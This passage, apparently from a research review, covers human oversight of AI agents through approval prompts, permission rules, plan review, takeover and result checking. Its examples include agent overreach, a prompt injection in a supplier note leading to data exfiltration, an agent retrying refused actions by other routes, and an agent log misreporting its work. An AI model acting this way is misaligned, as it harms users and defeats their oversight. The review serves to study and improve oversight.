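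Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. They supervised each kind of task twice, once using the model's checkpoints and once checking only at the end. With the checkpoints, the average time fell from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. The checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer.

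These savings are probably larger than users would see in practice, because the agent made an error in every run that the team compared. At the reliability rates the team fed into the model, about a third of runs would have had no error, and in those runs the extra checks would only have added time. The placement of the checks may matter less than their number. In a separate simulation, schedules that placed a suitable number of checks at random were almost as fast as the model's.

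The model also assumes that people notice an error whenever they check, but participants in the preliminary study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 runs. It also assumes that the agent can fix any mistake by redoing the work, which isn't true once an email has reached the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Magentic-UI's action guard already requests approval based on what an action could do.

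### Approval fatigue

The timing model includes the seconds that each check takes, but not the check's effect on the next one. Approval fatigue is the tendency to examine requests less carefully, or simply approve them, after seeing many. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval during a task, and warn that one coding job can produce dozens of prompts. Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce the number of prompts, but the permission remains after the task that made it seem reasonable. Some people turn prompts off, and automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

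Turan's simulation, described earlier, assumed a fatigue curve. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 real reviewers of agent-written code over seven months in 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers asked for changes half as often. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

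Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. But Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, which would have justified more approvals and fewer comments. Researchers could distinguish better code from less careful reviewing by planting equally serious faults early and late in the period and counting how many the reviewers catch.

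### Rules written in advance

Standing rules could reduce the number of prompts while letting users keep control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they could neither inspect nor control. With a standing rule, the user decides once and the software applies that decision from then on.

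Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, errands and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks it had received. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each participant used one of three designs:

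- **Approval of each action:** the participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a model, Claude Sonnet 5, had judged the actions before the study. It allowed eight and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **User-written rules:** the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

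| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, with an interval from 3.2 to 25.8. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added 19 people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without them.

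The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not clearly save time compared with approving each action. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, including those whose rules let the most overreach through.

The rules blocked so little because most of them left the decision to participants, who set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and only 10 to "allow". As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions led to approval prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

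Approval fatigue is a poor explanation for these approvals. People asked to approve each action saw the most prompts but approved the smallest share of overreach, and the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes. People who had written rules may have felt protected and relaxed when a prompt appeared, but this can't be tested with Yan's data. The groups also saw different sets of prompts, which makes their approval rates hard to compare.

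### Broad rules and narrow rules

Yan's result shows that four broad rules protected people poorly over one simulated day. It is much weaker evidence against standing rules in general, because only 26 of the 140 rules settled anything in advance. The "never" rules automatically blocked 31 overreach actions but also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

That drawback arose because the categories were broad. The assistant needed to delete a duplicate itinerary, but it also tried to delete an old work timesheet. "Never" would have blocked both deletions and "allow" would have permitted both, so "ask" was a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know in advance what the assistant would try to delete.

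Private information was different, because both actions in that category were overreach. A "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. If all 35 had chosen it, with everything else unchanged, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40% to 54%, matching automated review. When participants set the rules, they did not know that this one would block only overreach. More of them might have chosen it if the interface had shown examples of what each rule would cover.

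Narrower rules could avoid some of these problems. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers such rules in the approval prompt. For example, when an agent asks to search a file, the user can allow searches in that file alone or throughout its folder. If the agent later tries to search somewhere else, ConLeash prompts the user again.

In a study, 16 participants chose a limited "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash. With ordinary prompts, where "always allow" covered everything a tool could do, they chose it in 13.3%. People therefore seem more willing to commit to a rule when it is narrow and they are deciding on a real case. Unlike Yan's results, these figures do not measure whether participants then stopped more harmful actions.

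People's choices may also be consistent enough to base rules on in particular situations. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an assistant should share in a range of invented scenarios. Each person's answers were fairly consistent within a context, and a model trained on them predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But participants often allowed more than was appropriate, so a system that learns from their decisions could learn their mistakes. In Yan's rules group, for instance, 17 of the 23 people who saw a prompt about reading their private messages approved it, so an assistant that learned from those approvals might have begun reading such messages without asking.

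Applying a rule also requires identifying the actions it covers. Yan's proxy, the small program that applies rules to an agent's tool calls, uses a language model to sort tools into categories. The model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, but not the details of a particular call, so it cannot distinguish a harmless use of a flexible tool from a dangerous one.

Yan tested the proxy on 120 tools, many of them deliberately difficult, that three people had labelled. With a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, the proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan concludes that the sorting is not reliable enough to be a security barrier by itself. These errors did not affect the 113 participants,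 because Yan had assigned the 18 actions to categories by hand.

### What the prompt should show

Even a careful person who is prompted at the right time can approve a harmful action if the harm depends on earlier steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

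*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompts on cases like this. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. In the invoice case, it explained that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice records and was about to send it to the auditor. The user still had to decide whether that broke the instructions.

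The team recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each prompt. Each person judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
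| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 out of 120 with the first prompt to 39 out of 120 with the third. They fell to 29 with the fourth prompt, but this further improvement is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the third and fourth prompts was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the fourth, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

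For legitimate requests, the adjusted approval rate was 1.7 points lower with the fourth prompt than with the third, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. Hossain and colleagues therefore can't rule out that the fourth prompt makes people refuse noticeably more useful work. That prompt took less time than the full log, although both took about twice as long as the short description.

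The fourth prompt did no better than the full log when the harm depended on several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. The sample is small, but the team designed the prompt for this kind of case. The team suggests that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better.

The study also gave participants only correct statements. In real use, a monitoring program has to trace where each file came from, and it can miss violations. The team's monitor caught 107 of 120 in a separate test. A user who has learned to trust the statements might not look for violations the monitor missed, and Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested how people respond to wrong or incomplete statements.

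The monitor can also block actions without human approval. When the team used it this way with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, attacks that led to an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software handle clear cases and showing people the ones where the monitor lacks evidence.

### What scripted actions leave out

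In the three main studies, on timing, rules and prompt content, the researchers scripted what the agent would do wrong, which made the groups easier to compare. Scripting also let Hossain and colleagues arrange the same facts differently in two of their prompts, which would be difficult with an agent that behaved differently each time.

The scripts also made overreach and unsafe requests far more common than they would normally be. Overreach accounted for 7 of Yan's 18 actions, and half of the requests in the prompt study were unsafe. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people approved each kind at the same rates as in the study, those who saw the short description would approve five or six unsafe requests and refuse about 80 legitimate ones. With the combined effect, they would refuse about three more unsafe requests but also nearly 60 more legitimate ones. The approval rates would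 probably change too, since people who rarely see an unsafe request may stop looking for one.

Participants also had nothing of their own at stake. Someone might approve a $25 lounge pass in a simulation but refuse to pay for a real one. On the other hand, people who know researchers are watching may read prompts more carefully than they would at home.

Someone also has to decide which actions in a script are wrong, and people may not agree. Yan classified a call to the airport to confirm the flight as overreach, but 88% of the people who approved each action allowed it, as did everyone in the rules group who saw the prompt. They may have found the call helpful. Excluding it lowers the approval rates for overreach to 32%, 40% and 61% but doesn't change the order of the three designs. Turan found a similar problem with coding actions. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk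 judged 125 actions, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Finally, a scripted agent does not react to a refusal. In Yan's simulation, the assistant reported that it had skipped the action and moved on to the next one. A live agent might look for another way to do the same thing, such as deleting a file with a different command. Based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools let people distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. Researchers could test this on an open platform by having the agent retry a refused action in another form and counting how many people recognise it.

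## Testing plan review, monitoring and takeover

An approval prompt shows the user one action, while plan review, monitoring and takeover cover longer stretches of work. People tend to combine them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who give an agent limits in advance, draft a plan with it, watch it work and review the result afterwards. Researchers who test one mechanism alone may therefore learn little about how well the whole arrangement protects someone.

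### Comparing whole strategies

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen and colleagues, April 2026) compares four complete strategies, with 48 participants and a live web environment. It describes each strategy by its delegation structure, which determines who controls the work, and its engagement level, which is whether the person deals with single steps or the whole plan. For example, a shopper who approves every click and a shopper who approves a three-step plan both keep a veto, but at different levels. A shopper who lets the agent run and answers questions only about payments has handed over more control than either.

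Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people's success at stopping such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. In terms of the two-part harm formula, the choice of strategy affected how often problems arose more reliably than how often people stopped them.

A plan could have this effect in at least two ways. People might read it and remove the bad steps, or writing it might keep the agent on course even if nobody reads it. To separate the two, a researcher could add a group in which the agent writes a plan and the software accepts it automatically, which is a setting in Magentic-UI. If that group has just as few problem actions, the review contributed nothing.

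The weaker result for stopping problems also needs some caution, because a strategy that prevents problems leaves fewer for participants to stop. If participants stop 20 of 40 visible problems, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 35% to 65%. If they stop 5 of 10, the interval widens to about 24% to 76%, and a real improvement could easily go undetected. Participants may also have faced different mistakes, as in any study with a live agent.

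No strategy was best on every subjective measure, so participants' opinions were not enough to decide which one to build. The clearest differences between contexts were in how much participants trusted the agent.

### What people do to a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review and step-by-step supervision separately and together. Of the 347 people recruited online, 248 remained in the analysis after exclusions. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old. The six tasks were simulated, so no money moved. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some neither. Each group had 60 to 64 people.

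Three of the agent's initial plans were correct and three had flaws. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5 and recorded whether the final result was right.

| Task | Plan score before editing | Plan score after editing | Correct with no involvement | Correct with plan editing | Correct with step supervision | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
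| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. Some participants damaged plans that were already perfect and could not be improved. The largest drop was in the alarm task, where correct results fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit the plan but not supervise the steps. The differences between the four overall averages were not statistically reliable.

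The currency task shows how hard it was to repair a bad plan. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the agent put both transactions into one step. Its software could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out. The tutorial had explained this rule, and the screen had a button for splitting a step, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got the right result.

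Most participants did not notice the flaws in the plans. He and colleagues asked them whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In each group that could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% of participants trusted each of the three flawed plans. The plans were fluent, specific and laid out in numbered steps, and participants had little else to judge them by.

Some of these findings are probably out of date. A current agent would probably carry out two transactions from one step, and might handle the clumsy edits that confused GPT-3.5-turbo. The finding about trust is less likely to be outdated, since newer models write even more plausible plans.

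The plan for the trip to Japan was perfect, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. This happened after the planning stage, so editing the plan could not prevent it. Letting people supervise the steps raised correct results from 6% to 23%, the clearest benefit of supervision in the study, though most of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who counted problematic actions, whereas He and colleagues counted correct outcomes. A plan could keep an agent off an untrustworthy site and still lead it to the wrong hotel. In the 2025 study, people who took part in planning also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, which neither count includes.

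A good plan may also make people less watchful later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Relying on the plan in this way is risky with a system like Magentic-UI, whose agents often go beyond the wording of a step.

### Why visible mistakes get through

Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest an explanation for the weak results on stopping problems. Whether people intervened depended on the controls they had and on whether, as the agent worked, a risky moment seemed to need their judgment.

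An agent filling in a delivery form might enter a name, an address and a postcode, then tick a box that lets the shop pass the customer's phone number to other companies. The tick would appear on the screen for as long as the postcode did. The user could press the pause button in time, but nothing would distinguish this action from the three before it.

The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues shows where people got stuck. Participants faced 71 silent defects, which the compulsory checks did not reveal. They did some further checking in 65 of those cases, produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35, and recognised it in 30. They fixed 26 of those 30 and repaired two more defects by other routes. Recognising defects was therefore a much bigger obstacle than repairing them, although someone supervising a live browser has far less time to recognise a problem than a programmer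 reading a file.

One task shows why extra checking was often not enough. The agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this error. A participant had to think of trying a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, a warning at the start of a session would do little to help people catch a mistake twenty minutes later.

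Low stakes were another reason for looking less closely. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have given a serious one more attention. This is sensible, but it depends on the person knowing which tasks are serious, and the phone-number box also looks trivial.

An open platform is well suited to testing Chen and colleagues' explanation. Every participant would have the same pause button and supervise the same agent, which would tick the same box at the same point. For half of them, the screen would state that ticking the box shares personal data with outside companies. If more people in that group pressed pause, the improvement would have to come from recognising when to intervene, because both groups were equally able to pause the agent. The researcher would also need to put similar labels on harmless steps, to check that people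 weren't pausing whenever a label appeared.

### Recording how people take over

When people step in, they often prefer acting to explaining. In He and colleagues' study, participants specified an action themselves 445 times and gave the agent written feedback 254 times, counting comments before and after it acted. Takeover can therefore be a normal way of working as well as an emergency measure, and a log of takeovers shows how people share a task with the agent.

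CowCorpus, a 2026 dataset of such logs, contains 400 runs by 20 people using CowPilot, the browser extension that carries out each proposed step unless the user objects. Each person did ten assigned tasks and ten of their own choosing, such as finding information, comparing products or planning a schedule. The agent ran on GPT-4o. Together, the people and the agent took more than 4,200 actions.

The participants were aged 20 to 30, and most used AI several times a day. They could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the dataset may contain fewer confused or failed sessions than ordinary use would produce.

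Three measures are helpful for describing a run of this kind:

- **Intervention frequency:** how often the person steps in, here as the number of interventions divided by all actions in the run.
- **Intervention intensity:** how much the person does each time, here as the average number of human actions per intervention.
- **Handback rate:** the share of interventions after which the person returns control to the agent.

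In an invented run, a person uses an agent to book a museum ticket. The agent opens the site and reaches the calendar in four actions. The person steps in, chooses a different date in two actions, and presses resume. The agent fills in the form in four more actions. The person then steps in again and pays in two actions, which ends the task.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention frequency | 2 interventions ÷ 12 actions | 0.17 |
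| Intervention intensity | 4 human actions ÷ 2 interventions | 2 |
| Handback rate | 1 handback ÷ 2 interventions | 50% |

These measures describe how the person supervised, but not how well. The results would be the same if the person had changed a correct date to a wrong one.

The CowCorpus team found four styles of supervision. Hands-off supervisors never intervened. Hands-on overseers watched more closely and stepped in during the run. Collaborators solved the task together with the agent, and a fourth group took over from it fully. A low intervention frequency can therefore mean different things. Someone who steps in once and finishes the job intervenes about as often as someone who fixes one typing error, but has a much higher intensity and a handback rate of zero.

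Watching the agent also took time. On the assigned tasks, the agent worked for about 93 seconds on average and the person for about 24. Participants averaged 4.05 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly neutral, when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone.

### Predicting the next intervention

If an agent could tell when its user was about to step in, it could stop and ask at that moment and otherwise leave the user alone. The CowCorpus team trained two open models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, to predict this from the earlier actions, a screenshot and a text description of the page. They used 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing, and left out the hands-off supervisors, who had no interventions to predict.

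The test steps included 37 interventions. The table shows counts calculated from the published rates. The timing score is lower for predictions that come too early or too late.

| Predictor | Steps flagged, out of 251 | Interventions caught, out of 37 | Accuracy | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts an intervention | 251 | 37 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| Never predicts an intervention | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
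| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 68.1% | 0.262 |
| Gemma 27B before training | about 222 | 34 | 23.9% | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 16 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

The team's main result is an improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points in accuracy over the untrained models, which overstates how good the trained models are. Before training, Gemma flagged nearly nine steps in ten, so it had a lot of room to improve. After training, it was exactly as accurate as a rule that never predicts an intervention, which does well because people left the agent alone on most steps. Trained LLaVA, at 81.7%, was slightly less accurate than that rule.

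When trained Gemma flagged a step, it was right half the time, compared with about one time in five for the three commercial models. That would spare users many unnecessary interruptions. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions, and its timing score was only just above Claude's. Some of the misses may be less serious than they look, since a prompt one step early could still be useful.

Asking the commercial models to reason first made them worse at predicting when people would intervene in the basic test. Claude's score fell from 0.293 to 0.164 and Gemini's from 0.262 to 0.237. The team suggests that people often intervene on impulse, and that a model looking for a logical justification will tend to miss those interventions. The test had only 37 interventions, though, so a few different predictions could change the scores noticeably.

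The team also trained a separate version of LLaVA for each of the three remaining styles. Each version generally did best on its own group. The exception was the full-takeover group, where the version trained on hands-on overseers did better, probably because that group had provided only 11 intervention steps for training.

The team then added these models to a new version of the extension, PlowPilot. The agent stayed the same, but it now asked for the user's input only when the model predicted that an intervention was likely. Sixteen people rated PlowPilot on six questions about effort, control, speed and similar matters. Their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than earlier ratings of CowPilot, which the team describes as an increase in usefulness. The average rating for speed rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

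Only four of the 16 participants had used both systems, and the other 12 were new. The four had accepted an invitation sent to all 20 original participants, and people who disliked the first version may have been less likely to return. The team combined the two groups after finding no significant difference between them, but comparing four people with 12 would reveal only very large differences. For two of the six questions, the team reached that conclusion by using a looser standard than the usual 5% threshold. Participants were not randomly assigned, so some of the gain may come from who took part. None of the six questions measured how many of the agent's mistakes people caught.

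### When people step in and when they should

A model trained on interventions learns what people noticed, disliked or wanted to do themselves. If a user overlooks a harmful action, the log records a step without an intervention, and the model learns not to alert the user in similar situations.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, ten of them harmful. Users step in 12 times, four times to stop a harmful action and eight times because they want a different colour or an earlier train. A model that predicted their behaviour perfectly would pause for input at those 12 steps and get a perfect score, but it would miss the same six harmful actions that the users missed. A model trained on Dissanayake and colleagues' sessions would have the same problem, because participants left most of the silent defects in place.

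The hands-off supervisors are the extreme case, because a model cannot learn when to ask from their runs, and if it matched their style it would never ask them anything. Some of them may have had an agent that made no mistakes, but others may have stopped paying attention, and a prompt could help those supervisors most.

Prompting users less often also changes how they monitor the agent. CowPilot users are meant to follow every step, so they may catch a mistake that no software has flagged. PlowPilot's users were glad not to have to monitor the agent continuously. If they look away between prompts, a step that the model wrongly classifies as safe may run unobserved, and the prediction errors matter more than they did in the test.

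Predictions of user behaviour are still useful for questions of taste. An agent that predicts its user will want to choose a seat can stop at the seating plan, and a wrong prediction wastes only a few seconds. For payments, deletions and messages to other people, a fixed approval step is safer because it doesn't depend on what earlier users happened to notice.

Researchers need a second set of labels, in addition to the log of interventions, to teach a model when people should step in. Reviewers who know the user's request and can see the whole trace would mark each step that needed a person's decision, whether or not anyone had intervened. Comparing those labels with the log would show which necessary interventions people missed and which of their interventions were matters of preference. A team could then train one model on the log and another on the reviewers' labels, and plant the same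 harmful actions for users of both. They would count how many of those actions weren't stopped and how often each model interrupted unnecessarily.

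## Testing whether people can check an agent's work

When twelve people tried Magentic-UI, eight said they would like to leave it running, do something else and review the result later. For users like these, the final check may be the only chance to catch a mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, ran three studies of how well people do this check. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

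### Three tasks at once

In the first study, each participant had an hour and ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and retry tasks.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 9 | 1 | The log listed three added items, but the cart contained two |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a spreadsheet | 10 | 5 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section |
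| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent guessed a child's ticket price that it could not find |

More than half of the completed attempts were wrong, 16 out of 31. Another 11 attempts ran out of time or hit technical errors.

The participant with the wrong food order had checked it by reading the log. They believed the log, but it was only the agent's account of what it had done, and it didn't match the cart. In the aquarium task, the agent guessed the child's price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none found the right answer.

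Other choices were even harder to spot. The aquarium has separate prices for Washington State residents, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. The team counted such defaults as correct unless the participant had specified something else, so stricter marking could have found more errors.

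People can evidently find an agent easy to use and still finish with wrong results. Mozannar and colleagues report that Magentic-UI scored 74.58 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, and that nine of the twelve participants agreed it was easy to use.

That score comes from the 2025 Magentic-UI paper. It almost certainly describes the same sessions as the 2026 paper, so the two papers together provide evidence from twelve people, not 24. Both report twelve participants, one-hour sessions and nearly identical tasks, and both attribute the same remarks to the same participant numbers. The 2026 paper also mentions that the study informed several projects.

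The results reflect the combined performance of the person and the agent. Because no group accepted every answer unchecked, the results cannot show how many errors the participants' checking prevented.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays:

- **Flowchart:** boxes show the agent's main actions, and arrows show their order.
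- **Citation:** a short written answer has underlined claims that link to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist shows what the answer has to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent made, such as that a family buying museum passes doesn't want to bring guests.

Twelve people tested the displays, including eight from the first study. They judged whether finished answers from real GPT-4o runs were correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given. The researchers made the displays by hand, and the full trace was always available. Each display came with two incorrect answers and one correct answer. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

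| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on wrong answers | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Success on right answers | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
| Average preference rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The specification had the best results, but the tasks were not balanced. Each display had its own three questions, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. The marking also differed between displays. The team accepted "insufficient information" as a valid response for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

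The specification also took the longest, and participants consulted the original trace eight times while using it, versus four for the flowchart and two for citations. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra reading. The comparison gave the team a reason to develop the specification further, but it doesn't establish that specifications help people catch more errors.

### Why a sensible process misleads

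When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

A good run and a bad run can follow the same outline. One question asked for highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. Any sensible agent would open a review site, find popular hikes and read the reviews, but the answer depends on whether it also checked that the reviewers had children. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had skipped this check. A summary that reduced the work to "read the reviews" would have left out the detail that exposed the error.

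Bayes' rule shows how little a sensible outline can reveal:

**P(wrong | looks sensible) = P(looks sensible | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(looks sensible)**

Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. A user who sees a sensible process should lower their estimate of the chance of a wrong answer only from 50% to 47%. Suppose the user instead checks a specific detail that is fine for 95% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. If the detail is fine, the estimate should fall to 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show why checking one well-chosen detail can be more useful than carefully reading the whole outline.

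Explanations can have a similar effect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who received an AI-written explanation trusted and relied on the AI more than people who had only the source document, and they were worse at detecting the AI's errors.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which confidence in the AI's answer was low. Seeing the model's top two answers made people more accurate when the AI was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. Someone checking the aquarium result could likewise look up the child's price before opening the agent's trace.

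### Faster checking, but no more errors caught

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to Magentic-UI's existing trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers from GPT-5 runs, four with the existing display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of displays and tasks this time. Participants could use a web browser freely and had a target of five minutes per answer.

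The counts in the table again follow from the published percentages and averages.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overall | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
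| Confidence when accepting a right answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, although the 95% interval includes zero. Accuracy did not meaningfully improve. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and the small overall gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new one. With so few judgments, the study could have missed a real improvement or decline.

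The new display's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the existing display, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so someone who rechecked whenever they felt unsure would have rechecked many of the wrong answers. With the new display, people were about equally confident either way. The increase in confidence when accepting wrong answers was large, but its interval only just excludes zero.

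The green ticks may be part of the reason, as the researchers suggest. They ticked every requirement that was described as met in the agent's trace, even if it had not been met. A tick therefore looked like the result of an independent check but only repeated what the agent had written.

Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, but some errors were elsewhere. One question asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined. The agent named one person, but the correct answer had three. Checking the person it named would reveal nothing wrong, because the mistake was leaving out the other two.

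People may check an agent's work even less well in daily life than they did in this study. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may also have narrowed the difference in results between the displays. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in daily life, especially when little was at stake.

### Finding a fact is easier than catching an error

The AgentGUI study looks more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues asked eight people questions about recorded agent runs. Each participant viewed one run in AgentGUI and a different one in the standard dashboard for the Hermes agent.

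| | Hermes dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

AgentGUI users were 38% faster and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because one participant scored only 50% with the dashboard. Without that session, average accuracy with the dashboard would have been about 84%.

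These questions tested whether people could find facts, such as which files the agent had produced or how long a stage had taken. Participants also knew from the quiz where to look. Someone checking an agent's work has no such list of questions. They have to suspect that something is wrong, decide what evidence would confirm it, and then find that evidence. AgentGUI makes the last step faster, which helps a user who already suspects a problem.

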